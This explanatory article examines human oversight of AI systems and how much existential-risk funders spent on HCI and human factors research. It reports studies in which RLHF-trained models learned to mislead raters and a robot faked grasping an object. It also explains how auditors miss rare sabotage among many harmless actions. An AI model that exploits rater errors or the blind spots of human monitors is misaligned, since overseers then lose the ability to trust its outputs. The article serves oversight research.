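# Human-computer interaction and human factors as underfunded areas of AI oversight research

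## What does it mean for people to oversee an AI system?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work people do to keep an AI system's outputs and actions acceptable. They rate its answers, approve or block its planned actions, and review its records afterwards. Many plans for keeping advanced AI safe depend on this work. Researchers in human-computer interaction and human factors have studied people in comparable jobs for decades, but mostly outside the community that philanthropists fund to reduce extreme risks from AI.

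*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when its behaviour creates a risk. A person who can see a fault but cannot correct it is responsible for a system they do not control, and Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight of this kind produces only an illusion of human control.

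### Rating, approving and auditing

A company building an AI system to write software might pay people, before release, to compare programs the system has written and say which is better. The company uses thousands of these judgments together as a training signal, but the raters never stop the system from doing anything.

Once the system is working for a customer, an engineer may have to approve each command before it runs, or watch the system and interrupt when something looks wrong. The engineer's mistakes take effect at once. Later, an auditor may read a sample of the logs, or the cases flagged by an automated filter, to look for sabotage, security holes or ordinary errors. The auditor usually has more time than the engineer, but the harm may already be done.

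*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), expects automated filters to raise alarms and people to confirm any costly response. It also notes that the auditors may often be unfamiliar with the code they are reviewing.

Gaube and colleagues instead divide oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In the systemic layer, a developer monitors performance across many patients and retrains the system if it drifts. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces laws and contracts. Their definition concerns AI systems in use, so it fits approval and auditing better than rating outputs during training. Rating also needs a longer explanation because its effects are indirect.

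### How human feedback trains a model

Human feedback means people's judgments of AI outputs, which developers use as a training signal. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward, and changes to get more of it. For most useful tasks, nobody can write down a formula for the reward, but people can often recognise a good result.

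In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained AI systems using human judgments of their behavior. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and chose the clip that better matched a short description of the task. A typical choice took three to five seconds. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took one evaluator less than an hour.

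With a language model the procedure runs as follows.

1. A rater reads a prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one.
2. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to a large collection of these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a score.
3. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the developers' training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read these answers.

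The second step rests on a simple equation, the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A leads by one point and about 88% if A leads by two. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The equation has no term for truth or correctness, so they affect the score only to the extent that they influenced the raters.

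Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Random mistakes are fairly harmless because they cancel out over enough comparisons. But when mistakes lean in the same direction, the reward model learns them as though they were preferences.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a general-purpose language model at OpenAI. They hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. The contractors first wrote example answers, which the team used for an initial round of training, and then ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts. The resulting model was called InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang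 and colleagues said they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and did not claim to have captured human values in general.

RLHF no longer dominates training as it did when ChatGPT appeared. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; September 2026 edition) describes it as one part of a longer process. Developers now also train models on problems that can be checked automatically, such as mathematics with known answers, and use AI systems to produce much of the feedback that people once gave. The human share of the work has shrunk and moved toward the harder cases. Lambert reports that AI-generated preference data performs about as well as human data in academic studies, but that leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage, and that people still have to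 establish the correct answers used to evaluate models.

### A rater with two programs

AISI's agenda mentions a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Suppose a rater sees a request for a program that merges two customer lists and removes duplicates. Program A is short, has no comments, and works. Program B has tidy comments and comes with a confident paragraph about how it handles incomplete records, but it crashes on the first customer who has no email address. The rater has only a few minutes and cannot run either program, so they pick B because it looks more carefully thought out.

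One such choice does little damage, but other raters face similar pairs with the same handicap, and many will make the same reasonable guess. The reward model then learns to predict approval from comments and confident explanations, but not from crashes that no rater noticed, so it gives high scores to programs that resemble B. Training makes the language model produce more of these programs, although nobody asked for deception. When raters assess the new version, they may well report an improvement.

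OpenAI encountered a small version of this problem in 2017. A robot trained to grasp an object learned instead to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers dealt with this by redesigning what the human evaluators saw, adding thick white lines to the scene to help them judge depth.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for the effect in language models. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Unlike the rater above, they could run the program and write their own tests. After the model was trained with RLHF, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, although the programs were barely more correct. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose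 from 29.6% to 47.9%. The retrained model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs passed. The code's appearance had little to do with the increase.

Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of code to train a reward model, so they simulated one by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. This limits the coding result, although the simulated model agreed with the students' verdicts almost as well as the students agreed with one another. The other half of the study does not have this limitation, because one of its reward models was based on real preferences from users of a public chatbot-comparison site. In that half, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge answers about a long text, and their acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the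 models improved at the task and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The study used only small models, and evaluators with more time might have done better.

The company can often run the code to see whether it works, which is why automatic checks have taken over part of the rater's job. But a check covers only what somebody thought to check, as the two simple tests in the experiment illustrate, and there may be nothing to run for a legal argument or a research plan.

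### Scalable oversight

Researchers use the name scalable oversight for methods that should let people supervise AI correctly on tasks they cannot judge unaided. The term's emphasis has shifted somewhat. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) mainly addressed how developers could make the most of limited human oversight, for example by combining a few thorough evaluations with many less demanding, approximate ones. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues focused on whether people are able to supervise a model well. They want supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance, including when a model has knowledge that its supervisors lack. Some researchers at Google DeepMind now prefer the term amplified oversight, because "scalable" can also suggest merely reviewing more outputs.

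AISI's agenda describes the common idea as reducing a hard judgment to easier ones that people can make reliably. An AI assistant might run program B for the rater and point to the line where it crashes, so the rater has much less to judge. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. These methods change where human judgment enters, but they still depend on that judgment being good.

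Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends AI assistance for human raters, but warns that a rater who receives the answer along with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, in which case the human check would add nothing.

### The fields that study overseers

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use computer systems and how to design those systems for them. Its researchers build interfaces, watch people use them, and run experiments in which different users see different versions. Such an experiment could vary the rater's screen, for example by including or leaving out a button that runs the code, or by showing the AI's explanation before or after the rater has formed a view. HCI researchers have studied at length how people respond to automated advice, and the Google DeepMind document draws on that research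 for its warning about deference.

Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the study of human performance and error in work with machines. It overlaps with HCI, but it typically studies trained operators in cockpits or control rooms, and its concerns include attention, fatigue, workload and the handover of control in an emergency. Gaube and colleagues point to decades of research on people and automation in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. That research is most relevant to approving and auditing. For instance, AISI's agenda notes that an auditor may see records that are almost all fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive enough to catch the rare failure.

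Computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) studies how groups use computers to work together. Much of the research on crowdsourcing (splitting a job among many people online) and annotation (labelling data) comes from this community. It examines the conditions raters work under, including their instructions, their pay, the quality checks, and what happens when they disagree. Several of the questions that Lambert lists as open in RLHF belong to this field, including whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values, whether repetitive labelling changes a person's preferences, and whether a developer should treat disagreement between raters as noise or as information.

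### The funders, and a puzzle

Existential-risk philanthropy in AI is private giving that aims to reduce the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Its best-known funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025 and appears under that name in most of the older literature. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has supported AI safety since 2015 and has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion across all causes, including malaria and farm animals. Smaller funders of AI safety include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund.

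These safety plans rely on human judgment, but the fields that study how people make judgments when using machines were mostly outside the safety community that such funders supported. As late as 2025, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues presented *Human-AI Complementarity* as one of the first concrete opportunities for HCI researchers to collaborate with researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They call amplified oversight "fundamentally an HCI problem". Their claim about collaboration comes from people who want the two groups to work together, and it is not evidence about funding.

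Low funding alone would not prove that the area is neglected. Coefficient Giving chooses causes by their importance, how little philanthropic money they already attract, and how much progress more money could buy. Research on human overseers looks important by the safety community's account. But universities, companies and public science agencies already fund HCI and human factors research, and findings about people checking today's programs may not apply to systems far more capable than those people.

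## How much existential-risk funding went to research on human overseers?

The answer depends heavily on which grants one counts. Under a strict definition, a grant counts only if its main purpose is to study how people behave when they supervise AI. A grant to study how often and why raters miss bugs would qualify, but one to develop a training method that needs fewer human labels would not. Even if the researchers hired hundreds of raters to develop that method, the raters would only be supplying data.

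Most of the public evidence concerns Coefficient Giving when it was called Open Philanthropy. It twice published long descriptions of the technical research it wanted to fund, and both included human oversight.

### The 2021 request for proposals

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (2021) invited applications for up to $1 million over two years, from people inside or outside universities. It named four research directions: measuring and forecasting risks, techniques for enhancing human feedback, interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), and truthful and honest AI.

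The case for the programme rested partly on the limits of human judgment. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal wrote in the background section that advanced systems might need reward signals for behaviour whose consequences are too difficult or slow for people to evaluate. They also worried that a system might deceive its evaluators if it had a sophisticated model of them.

Applicants in Open Philanthropy's human feedback direction had to develop general techniques for producing good reward signals where this would otherwise be too hard, expensive or slow, and the funder especially wanted them to train models with those techniques. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the longer description of this direction, gave the example of a powerful model trained with ordinary human feedback. It might avoid blatant theft but enter complicated financial contracts that amount to theft. Raters could penalise every action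 they did not understand, but the resulting model would be much less useful, and competitors might overtake it.

Cotra was most interested in projects that fine-tuned GPT-3 or a similar language model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. She also wanted non-expert raters to evaluate work that takes expertise, such as legal advice, medical advice, programming or physics, and she asked for systematic studies of how performance changes with the amount of human labour spent on feedback. An HCI team could have proposed, for example, to measure how much a programmer's second hour of checking improves on the first. But the project would have had to fit into a research direction meant to produce a better training signal.

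In April 2022, Open Philanthropy made grants to AI alignment projects working with deep learning systems. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, last updated in May 2025, lists 24 recipients and a total of $16,604,737. Seven of the recipients are in its human feedback category, all at American universities: Victor Veitch at Chicago, Mohit Iyyer at Massachusetts, Daniel Kang at Illinois, Faramarz Fekri at Georgia Tech, Greg Durrett at Texas, Samuel Bowman at New York University and Yoav Artzi at Cornell.

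Eight more recipients are listed under truthful and honest AI and six under interpretability. Neither funder published the amount for each direction. If every recipient had received the same sum, human feedback would have received about $4.8 million. Even that guess is of little use for estimating how much went to research on overseers, because the list gives only names and institutions, not which of the seven studied raters and which used them as a source of labels.

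The list also changed over time. An earlier version, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, totals $14,459,002, and Open Philanthropy published another totaling $15,700,072. The earlier list includes Gabriel Recchia under human feedback, but the latest does not. Three other people listed without an institution are also missing from the latest list, so his omission may reflect how the list was compiled rather than a withdrawn grant. It matters because he led the work that comes closest to the strict definition.

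### The grants that came closest

Open Philanthropy recommended $408,255 over two years to Modulo Research for Recchia's work on sandwiching experiments, datasets and capability evaluations. In a sandwiching experiment, the model is better at a task than the non-experts supervising it but worse than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get correct answers out of the model, and the experts then check how well they did. The non-experts are in roughly the position people would be in with a more advanced system, except that the experts know the right answers. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, so only part of this grant concerned human overseers.

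Open Philanthropy also paid Surge AI, a company that supplies human-labelled data, $126,250 under two contracts to help Recchia produce data for the same line of research. Open Philanthropy gave another $70,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research groups, for a set of questions that non-experts cannot answer even with the internet. Researchers can give people these questions along with an AI assistant and see whether the assistant leads them to the right answer or misleads them. These awards total $604,505 if the question set is counted in full, which is generous because it is a tool for research on overseers rather than the research itself.

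Some other grants were for scalable oversight, which can be studied without human participants by using a weak AI model in place of the human judge. Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 each to Jason Lee at Princeton, Samet Oymak at Michigan and Dimitris Papailiopoulos at Wisconsin–Madison for empirical and theoretical work on scalable oversight. It described each grant in only a sentence or two and mentioned no human participants. It gave another $40,000 to support a dataset and methods for alignment research led by Bowman, who also worked on measuring scalable oversight. These four grants bring the total to $944,505, which excludes Open Philanthropy's grants to Ought, a nonprofit that ran experiments with human participants.

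### The 2025 request for proposals

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy published a much larger request for technical safety research proposals. It planned to give $40 million, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. The request described 21 research areas, with stars beside the eight that Open Philanthropy favoured and a higher standard for applications in two others. "Reward hacking of human oversight" was among the remaining eleven.

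Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Here a model does it by exploiting its raters' mistakes, as in the coding experiment by Wen and colleagues. To be eligible for Open Philanthropy's funding, projects had to study settings in which people's assessments differ in important ways from correct ones. Open Philanthropy did not want projects that only showed how to fool a learned reward model.

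Among eligible projects, however, it preferred those in which a model exploits labeling errors to those that "simply observe the imperfections in human labels". It also preferred realistic training conditions and severe failures, where raters give high marks to egregiously bad outputs. It sought work on how a model that has learned to fool raters behaves when no reward is on offer. Suggested projects included repeating the experiment by Wen and colleagues with larger models and more realistic feedback, or with models that can correctly describe their raters' biases. Applicants could also test whether remedies such as debate still work when a model is trying to defeat them.

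These preferences would have affected a human factors researcher's chances of funding. Suppose one team wants to train a model on ratings from tired people and see whether it learns to hide its errors. Another wants to vary the length of raters' shifts and measure how many errors they miss, without training any model. The first project fits the request much better, although a company deciding how long its raters should work would need the second.

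One of the starred areas, control evaluations, also touched on human overseers. These evaluations test whether safety measures would still work if an AI system were deliberately trying to sabotage its developers. One of the example projects, which Open Philanthropy described in a single line, was to evaluate how well human auditing works as such a measure. The missing star beside the human oversight entry therefore somewhat understates the funder's interest in overseers.

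One public commenter on the request objected that too little of it concerned building systems that do what their developers intend. The commenter wanted more work on amplified oversight, particularly debate as a way of training models, but conceded that this takes near-frontier models and a lot of computing power, which AI companies have and universities mostly lack. The commenter did not prioritize studies of the people who judge the debates either.

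### Human-robot interaction at Berkeley

The best evidence against the claim of neglect is Open Philanthropy's funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the center. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of $11,955,246 over five more years. Open Philanthropy also gave $200,000 for students and postdoctoral researchers, $705,000 for continued work with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, $500,000 for interns, and $1,126,160 mostly for a computing cluster. These six grants total about $20 million, and there were others.

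The founding group included Tom Griffiths, a professor of psychology and cognitive science, and Anca Dragan, who runs the InterACT Lab. In the biography *Anca Dragan*, she describes the lab's subject as algorithms for human-robot interaction, with applications from assistive robots to autonomous cars. Open Philanthropy gave Dragan and her colleague Sergey Levine $1,450,016 for a four-year project, which they planned to begin by studying how a badly specified objective can make a robot misbehave. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* (2025), the lab later received $775,000, plus another $59,400 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

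Human-robot interaction is closely related to HCI, and these sums are far larger than the grants for sandwiching experiments. The sums are evidence against the claim that Open Philanthropy ignored research involving people.

But most of the planned work was about how machines can work out people's wishes or movements, rather than how an overseer can tell whether a machine has made a mistake. The center's proposed topics included inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. Dragan's research is on robots that have to take account of the people around them and coordinate with them.

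The center also proposed to study human inconsistency and the limits of human computation, because a machine that infers values from behaviour has to allow for people's errors. This topic overlaps with research on overseers, since a good account of those errors could help anyone who trains models on ratings. An algorithm designer would use that account to change how the machine learns, but a human factors researcher would also consider changing the overseer's screen, instructions or working hours. The center's list of topics was provisional, and some of the money may well have paid for experiments on supervision.

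Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology received a smaller award. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Algorithmic Alignment Group*, which reproduces Open Philanthropy's description, lists $30,000 for research on how people and AI systems interact in areas including value learning and debugging.

### How the total changes with the definition

The total for the grants described so far varies widely depending on which ones count as research on human overseers. Each row below adds to the one before it. The totals exclude Ought and the small award to Hadfield-Menell's group.

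| Grants counted | Running total |
|---|---|
| Recchia's experiments, the Surge AI contracts and the question set for non-experts | $604,505 |
| Also the three scalable oversight grants and Bowman's dataset | $944,505 |
| Also the 2022 human feedback grants, assuming an equal share for each recipient | about $5.8 million |
| Also the six grants to the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the three to Dragan's research | about $28 million |

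The $28 million figure is much too broad a measure of research on overseers because it includes a computing cluster and years of work on robot algorithms. The $5.8 million figure depends on a guess about the size of the grants and counts developing techniques as studying people. Under the strict definition, a figure near the two smaller totals is a better estimate, and including Ought would add substantially to it.

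Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025) estimates that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Transformer, a publication about AI, discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder. The $604,505 is about a twentieth of that estimate, but it includes two-year awards, so the annual share was probably smaller. Transformer doesn't break down its estimate, and "oversight" could mean methods tested only on models.

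These sums were small even within a small field. The British government's Alignment Project began with £15 million. By the time it announced its first awards, it had £27 million and 60 grant recipients.

### What the grant records leave out

Open Philanthropy's database is incomplete. When the organization published the Surge AI contracts, it explained that it does not usually publish pages for contractor agreements, so some of its spending on human data may be missing from the database. The $40 million in the 2025 request was a planned total for all 21 areas and does not show how much went to human oversight.

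The Long-Term Future Fund mostly supported small projects. In a report on the period ending in April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues counted 327 grants totaling $12.16 million in payments, an average of about $37,000 each. That could pay for a modest online experiment with raters, so the fund plausibly supported some experiments of this kind. But 52 grantees, who received a total of $1.41 million, asked the fund not to report their grants publicly.

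EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants made between 2017 and 2025 by the Long-Term Future Fund and three other funds. Visitors can filter the grants by fund, date, grantee and size, but not by research topic, so somebody would have to read the descriptions to count the studies of human overseers. EA Funds has since replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is difficult to assess for a different reason: it mainly funds organisations. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, and the stated purpose of nearly every grant is "general support". No recipient is recognisably an HCI or human factors group. But the fund recommended $548,000 for Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests AI systems, and $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell.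 Either could spend general support on experiments with people. The fund's 2024 round was smaller, at $19.86 million.

The records of these two funds do not show whether research on human overseers was underfunded, and they make it hard to defend a precise total for existential-risk philanthropy as a whole. Open Philanthropy's two requests are better evidence of what a large funder was looking for.

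### Public money for the same fields

HCI and human factors did not depend on existential-risk funders. In the United States, the National Science Foundation supports research in human-centred computing. The Federal Aviation Administration, NASA and the armed services have long paid for human factors research because mistakes by pilots, controllers and equipment operators can be fatal.

Public spending on these subjects is spread across many agencies and programmes, and there is no ready total to compare with Transformer's $12 million. A single public award could be large by the standards of AI safety philanthropy. When Open Philanthropy considered the Berkeley center in 2016, Russell already had about $280,000 from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and had applied for a National Science Foundation grant of roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Both sums were for his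 work on AI, so they indicate only the size of public grants, not the amount spent on HCI or human factors.

Public funding also makes a small philanthropic total less alarming, because a psychologist who wanted to study how people check a language model's answers could apply to a science agency. But the agency had no particular reason to ask what happens when the model knows much more than the person checking it, which was the question existential-risk funders cared about.

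## Why do people miss rare failures when they monitor automated systems?

Military interest in this question dates from the Second World War. British aircrews over the Bay of Biscay searched for German submarines by watching a radar screen for small blips, and they missed more blips as a flight went on. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* notes that these observers were extensively trained and clearly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why they were missing blips.

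### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth reproduced the job in a laboratory and published the results in 1948. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move round a blank white surface, one equal step per second, and had to report whenever it skipped a step. According to Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, the pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every hundred movements.

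The share of skips that participants reported fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals during a monitoring task the vigilance decrement. Later experiments with many other tasks found the same pattern, typically with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes.

A half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely. The experimenters told one group, which also watched a second display, to expect more skips when an aircraft on that display supposedly entered a "danger zone" after an hour, but this made no difference. Another group, which had to listen for a telephone, did worse overall but improved sharply when someone rang after an hour to tell them to try harder. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, treat the call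 as a useful interruption, since urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

The problem persisted when people monitored an automated system. In the 1970s, researchers for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, asked 52 people to monitor a mock-up of a future, highly automated air traffic display for two hours. The screen always showed sixteen targets, and ten times in each half hour the text beside one of them changed in a particular way. Participants took longer to notice the changes as the session went on.

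### Rare targets in still images

People miss rare targets in images that stay in front of them, as well as brief signals like the skips in Mackworth's clock test. The images are the closer comparison for an auditor reading an AI system's logs, who can look at each record for as long as necessary, as a radiologist can with an X-ray.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed people displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs and asked whether each display contained a tool. When half of the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This tendency to miss targets more often when they are rarer is called the low-prevalence effect.

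Expertise does little to stop people from missing rare failures. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 cases in a separate session, where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12%.

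In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a game about screening airport luggage. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The game had 78 kinds of illegal item, so a player could find contraband regularly and still miss a kind that almost never appeared. An auditor who often catches ordinary bugs could similarly miss rare sabotage.

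### Signal detection theory

A lower detection rate can mean that a person has become worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, or that the person now wants stronger evidence before raising an alarm. Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities by measuring both the hit rate, which is the share of harmful actions that get an alarm, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions that get one.

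Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A reviewer flags 80% of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones. She catches 8 harmful actions and misses 2, but she also flags about 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only 8 of her roughly 208 alarms are real, so a colleague who investigates them will find nothing wrong about 25 times out of 26. The reviewer is quite accurate, but there are so many harmless actions that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

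Her ability to tell the two kinds of action apart, called sensitivity, is

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about −2.05 for 2%. The reviewer's d' is therefore 0.84 − (−2.05), or about 2.9. Someone guessing at random would have equal hit and false-alarm rates, and so a d' of zero.

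The decision criterion is the amount of evidence she wants before she raises an alarm. A common measure is

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

A higher c means more reluctance to flag. Hers is about 0.6.

Suppose that after days of harmless actions she comes to expect nothing else and lets more doubtful cases pass. If her d' stays the same and her hit rate falls to 50%, her false-alarm rate under the formula is about 0.2%. Or suppose her standards stay the same but her mind wanders a quarter of the time, so she misses a quarter of what she would have flagged.

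| The reviewer | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 of 10 | about 200 | 4% | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Wants more evidence before flagging | 5 of 10 | about 19 | 21% | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Stops looking a quarter of the time | 6 of 10 | about 150 | 4% | 2.4 | 1.0 |

The reviewer who wants more evidence would probably please her colleague, since a much larger share of her alarms are worth investigating. She also makes fewer mistakes overall, 24 instead of 202. If all mistakes were equally harmful, she would be right to change her criterion. But she now misses five harmful actions instead of two, and one of those could do more harm than all the false alarms together.

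*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that this kind of reluctance explains most of the effect in visual search. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved toward answering "absent" by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift for psychology, while their sensitivity did not change reliably. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

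The shift was larger when the experimenters told people after each trial whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn not to expect anything. Few auditors find out immediately whether each decision was right, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem for them. Smaller studies also tended to find larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, and more than half of the eligible results lacked the data needed for the analysis. The direction of the effect is well established, but its usual size is less certain. Most of the studies used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time, far more often than the harmful actions in the example.

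### Have the watchers stopped seeing, or stopped reporting?

Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about what causes the vigilance decrement, the usual fall in detections during a watch. That year, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people became more reluctant to report signals, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor concluded that people became less able to detect them. Klein and Feltmate point out that Broadbent and Gregory's experiments did not produce the decrement.

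In 1979, Parasuraman proposed a compromise based on a review of earlier experiments, in which sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, such as a tone's normal loudness. But See and colleagues (1995) combined 138 experimental conditions from later studies and found that sensitivity fell in a much wider range of tasks.

Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that many of these losses of sensitivity might be illusory. Most vigilance tasks are so easy that participants raise hardly any false alarms. If participants then become more reluctant to respond, their hits can fall but their false alarms can hardly fall further, so the calculated d' can drop even if their sensitivity hasn't. To test this, they asked people to look for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they added the names of a few animals without four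 legs, which were similar enough to the targets to cause false alarms. Comparing responses to only the targets and these lures, they found that people became more reluctant to respond over time but no less able to tell the two apart.

Klein and Feltmate accept that some of the losses are false, but not that all of them are. They also stress lapses of attention. If the reviewer stops looking a quarter of the time, her apparent sensitivity drops from 2.9 to 2.4, although her judgment is as good as ever while she is paying attention. In a reanalysis of one large study, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared once the researchers allowed for lapses. Lapses matter in visual search too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded, as their title states, that *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind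 wandering*.

The explanation matters to employers because it affects which remedy will work. A person who has stopped paying attention may need a break, but one who no longer expects to find anything may start missing rare targets again right after it. If sensitivity really has fallen, the display may need to make harmful actions easier to see.

A more basic objection is that watching a pointer is unlike most jobs. The National Academies describe experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources of signals at once. Their performance hardly declined over several hours, although they missed signals throughout. But in a well-known experiment with three displays, performance fell faster than usual, and other researchers found that the benefit of a more demanding task soon runs out. Reading an AI system's code is more absorbing than watching Mackworth's clock, so an auditor's performance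 may not decline at the same rate, but even an auditor whose performance holds steady may not catch most of the problems.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

These experiments measure only whether a person notices a fault. In a factory or a cockpit, somebody also has to deal with it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, explained why automation makes both tasks harder. She drew on earlier research and reported no new experiment.

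Designers often automate a process because they think people are unreliable. But they can automate only the parts they know how to specify, so the operator gets an odd collection of tasks that were too difficult to automate, often with little support. Designers make mistakes too, and the operator has to cope with those.

An operator usually takes over from a machine because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than routine operation. But skills fade without practice, so someone who ran a plant by hand for years and then spent years watching a computer run it may be less able to take over when the computer fails. Bainbridge thought that the early automated plants relied on the experience of people who had once operated them manually. Later operators would not have that experience.

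Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge observed that plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. In an emergency there is no time for this, so operators can use only the information they already have in mind, and those who have been watching passively may not have much.

People are poorly suited to monitoring. Drawing on Mackworth's work, Bainbridge wrote that even a motivated person cannot keep watching for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm could do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

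"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more variables than a person can, and does it faster, the operator cannot verify each decision in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why that same judgment should decide when the computer is wrong. Researchers working on scalable oversight are trying to solve a very similar problem.

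Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so few chances to intervene. She suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. But simulators cannot reproduce failures that nobody has foreseen, so operators also need general strategies for dealing with them.

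### Situation awareness and taking over

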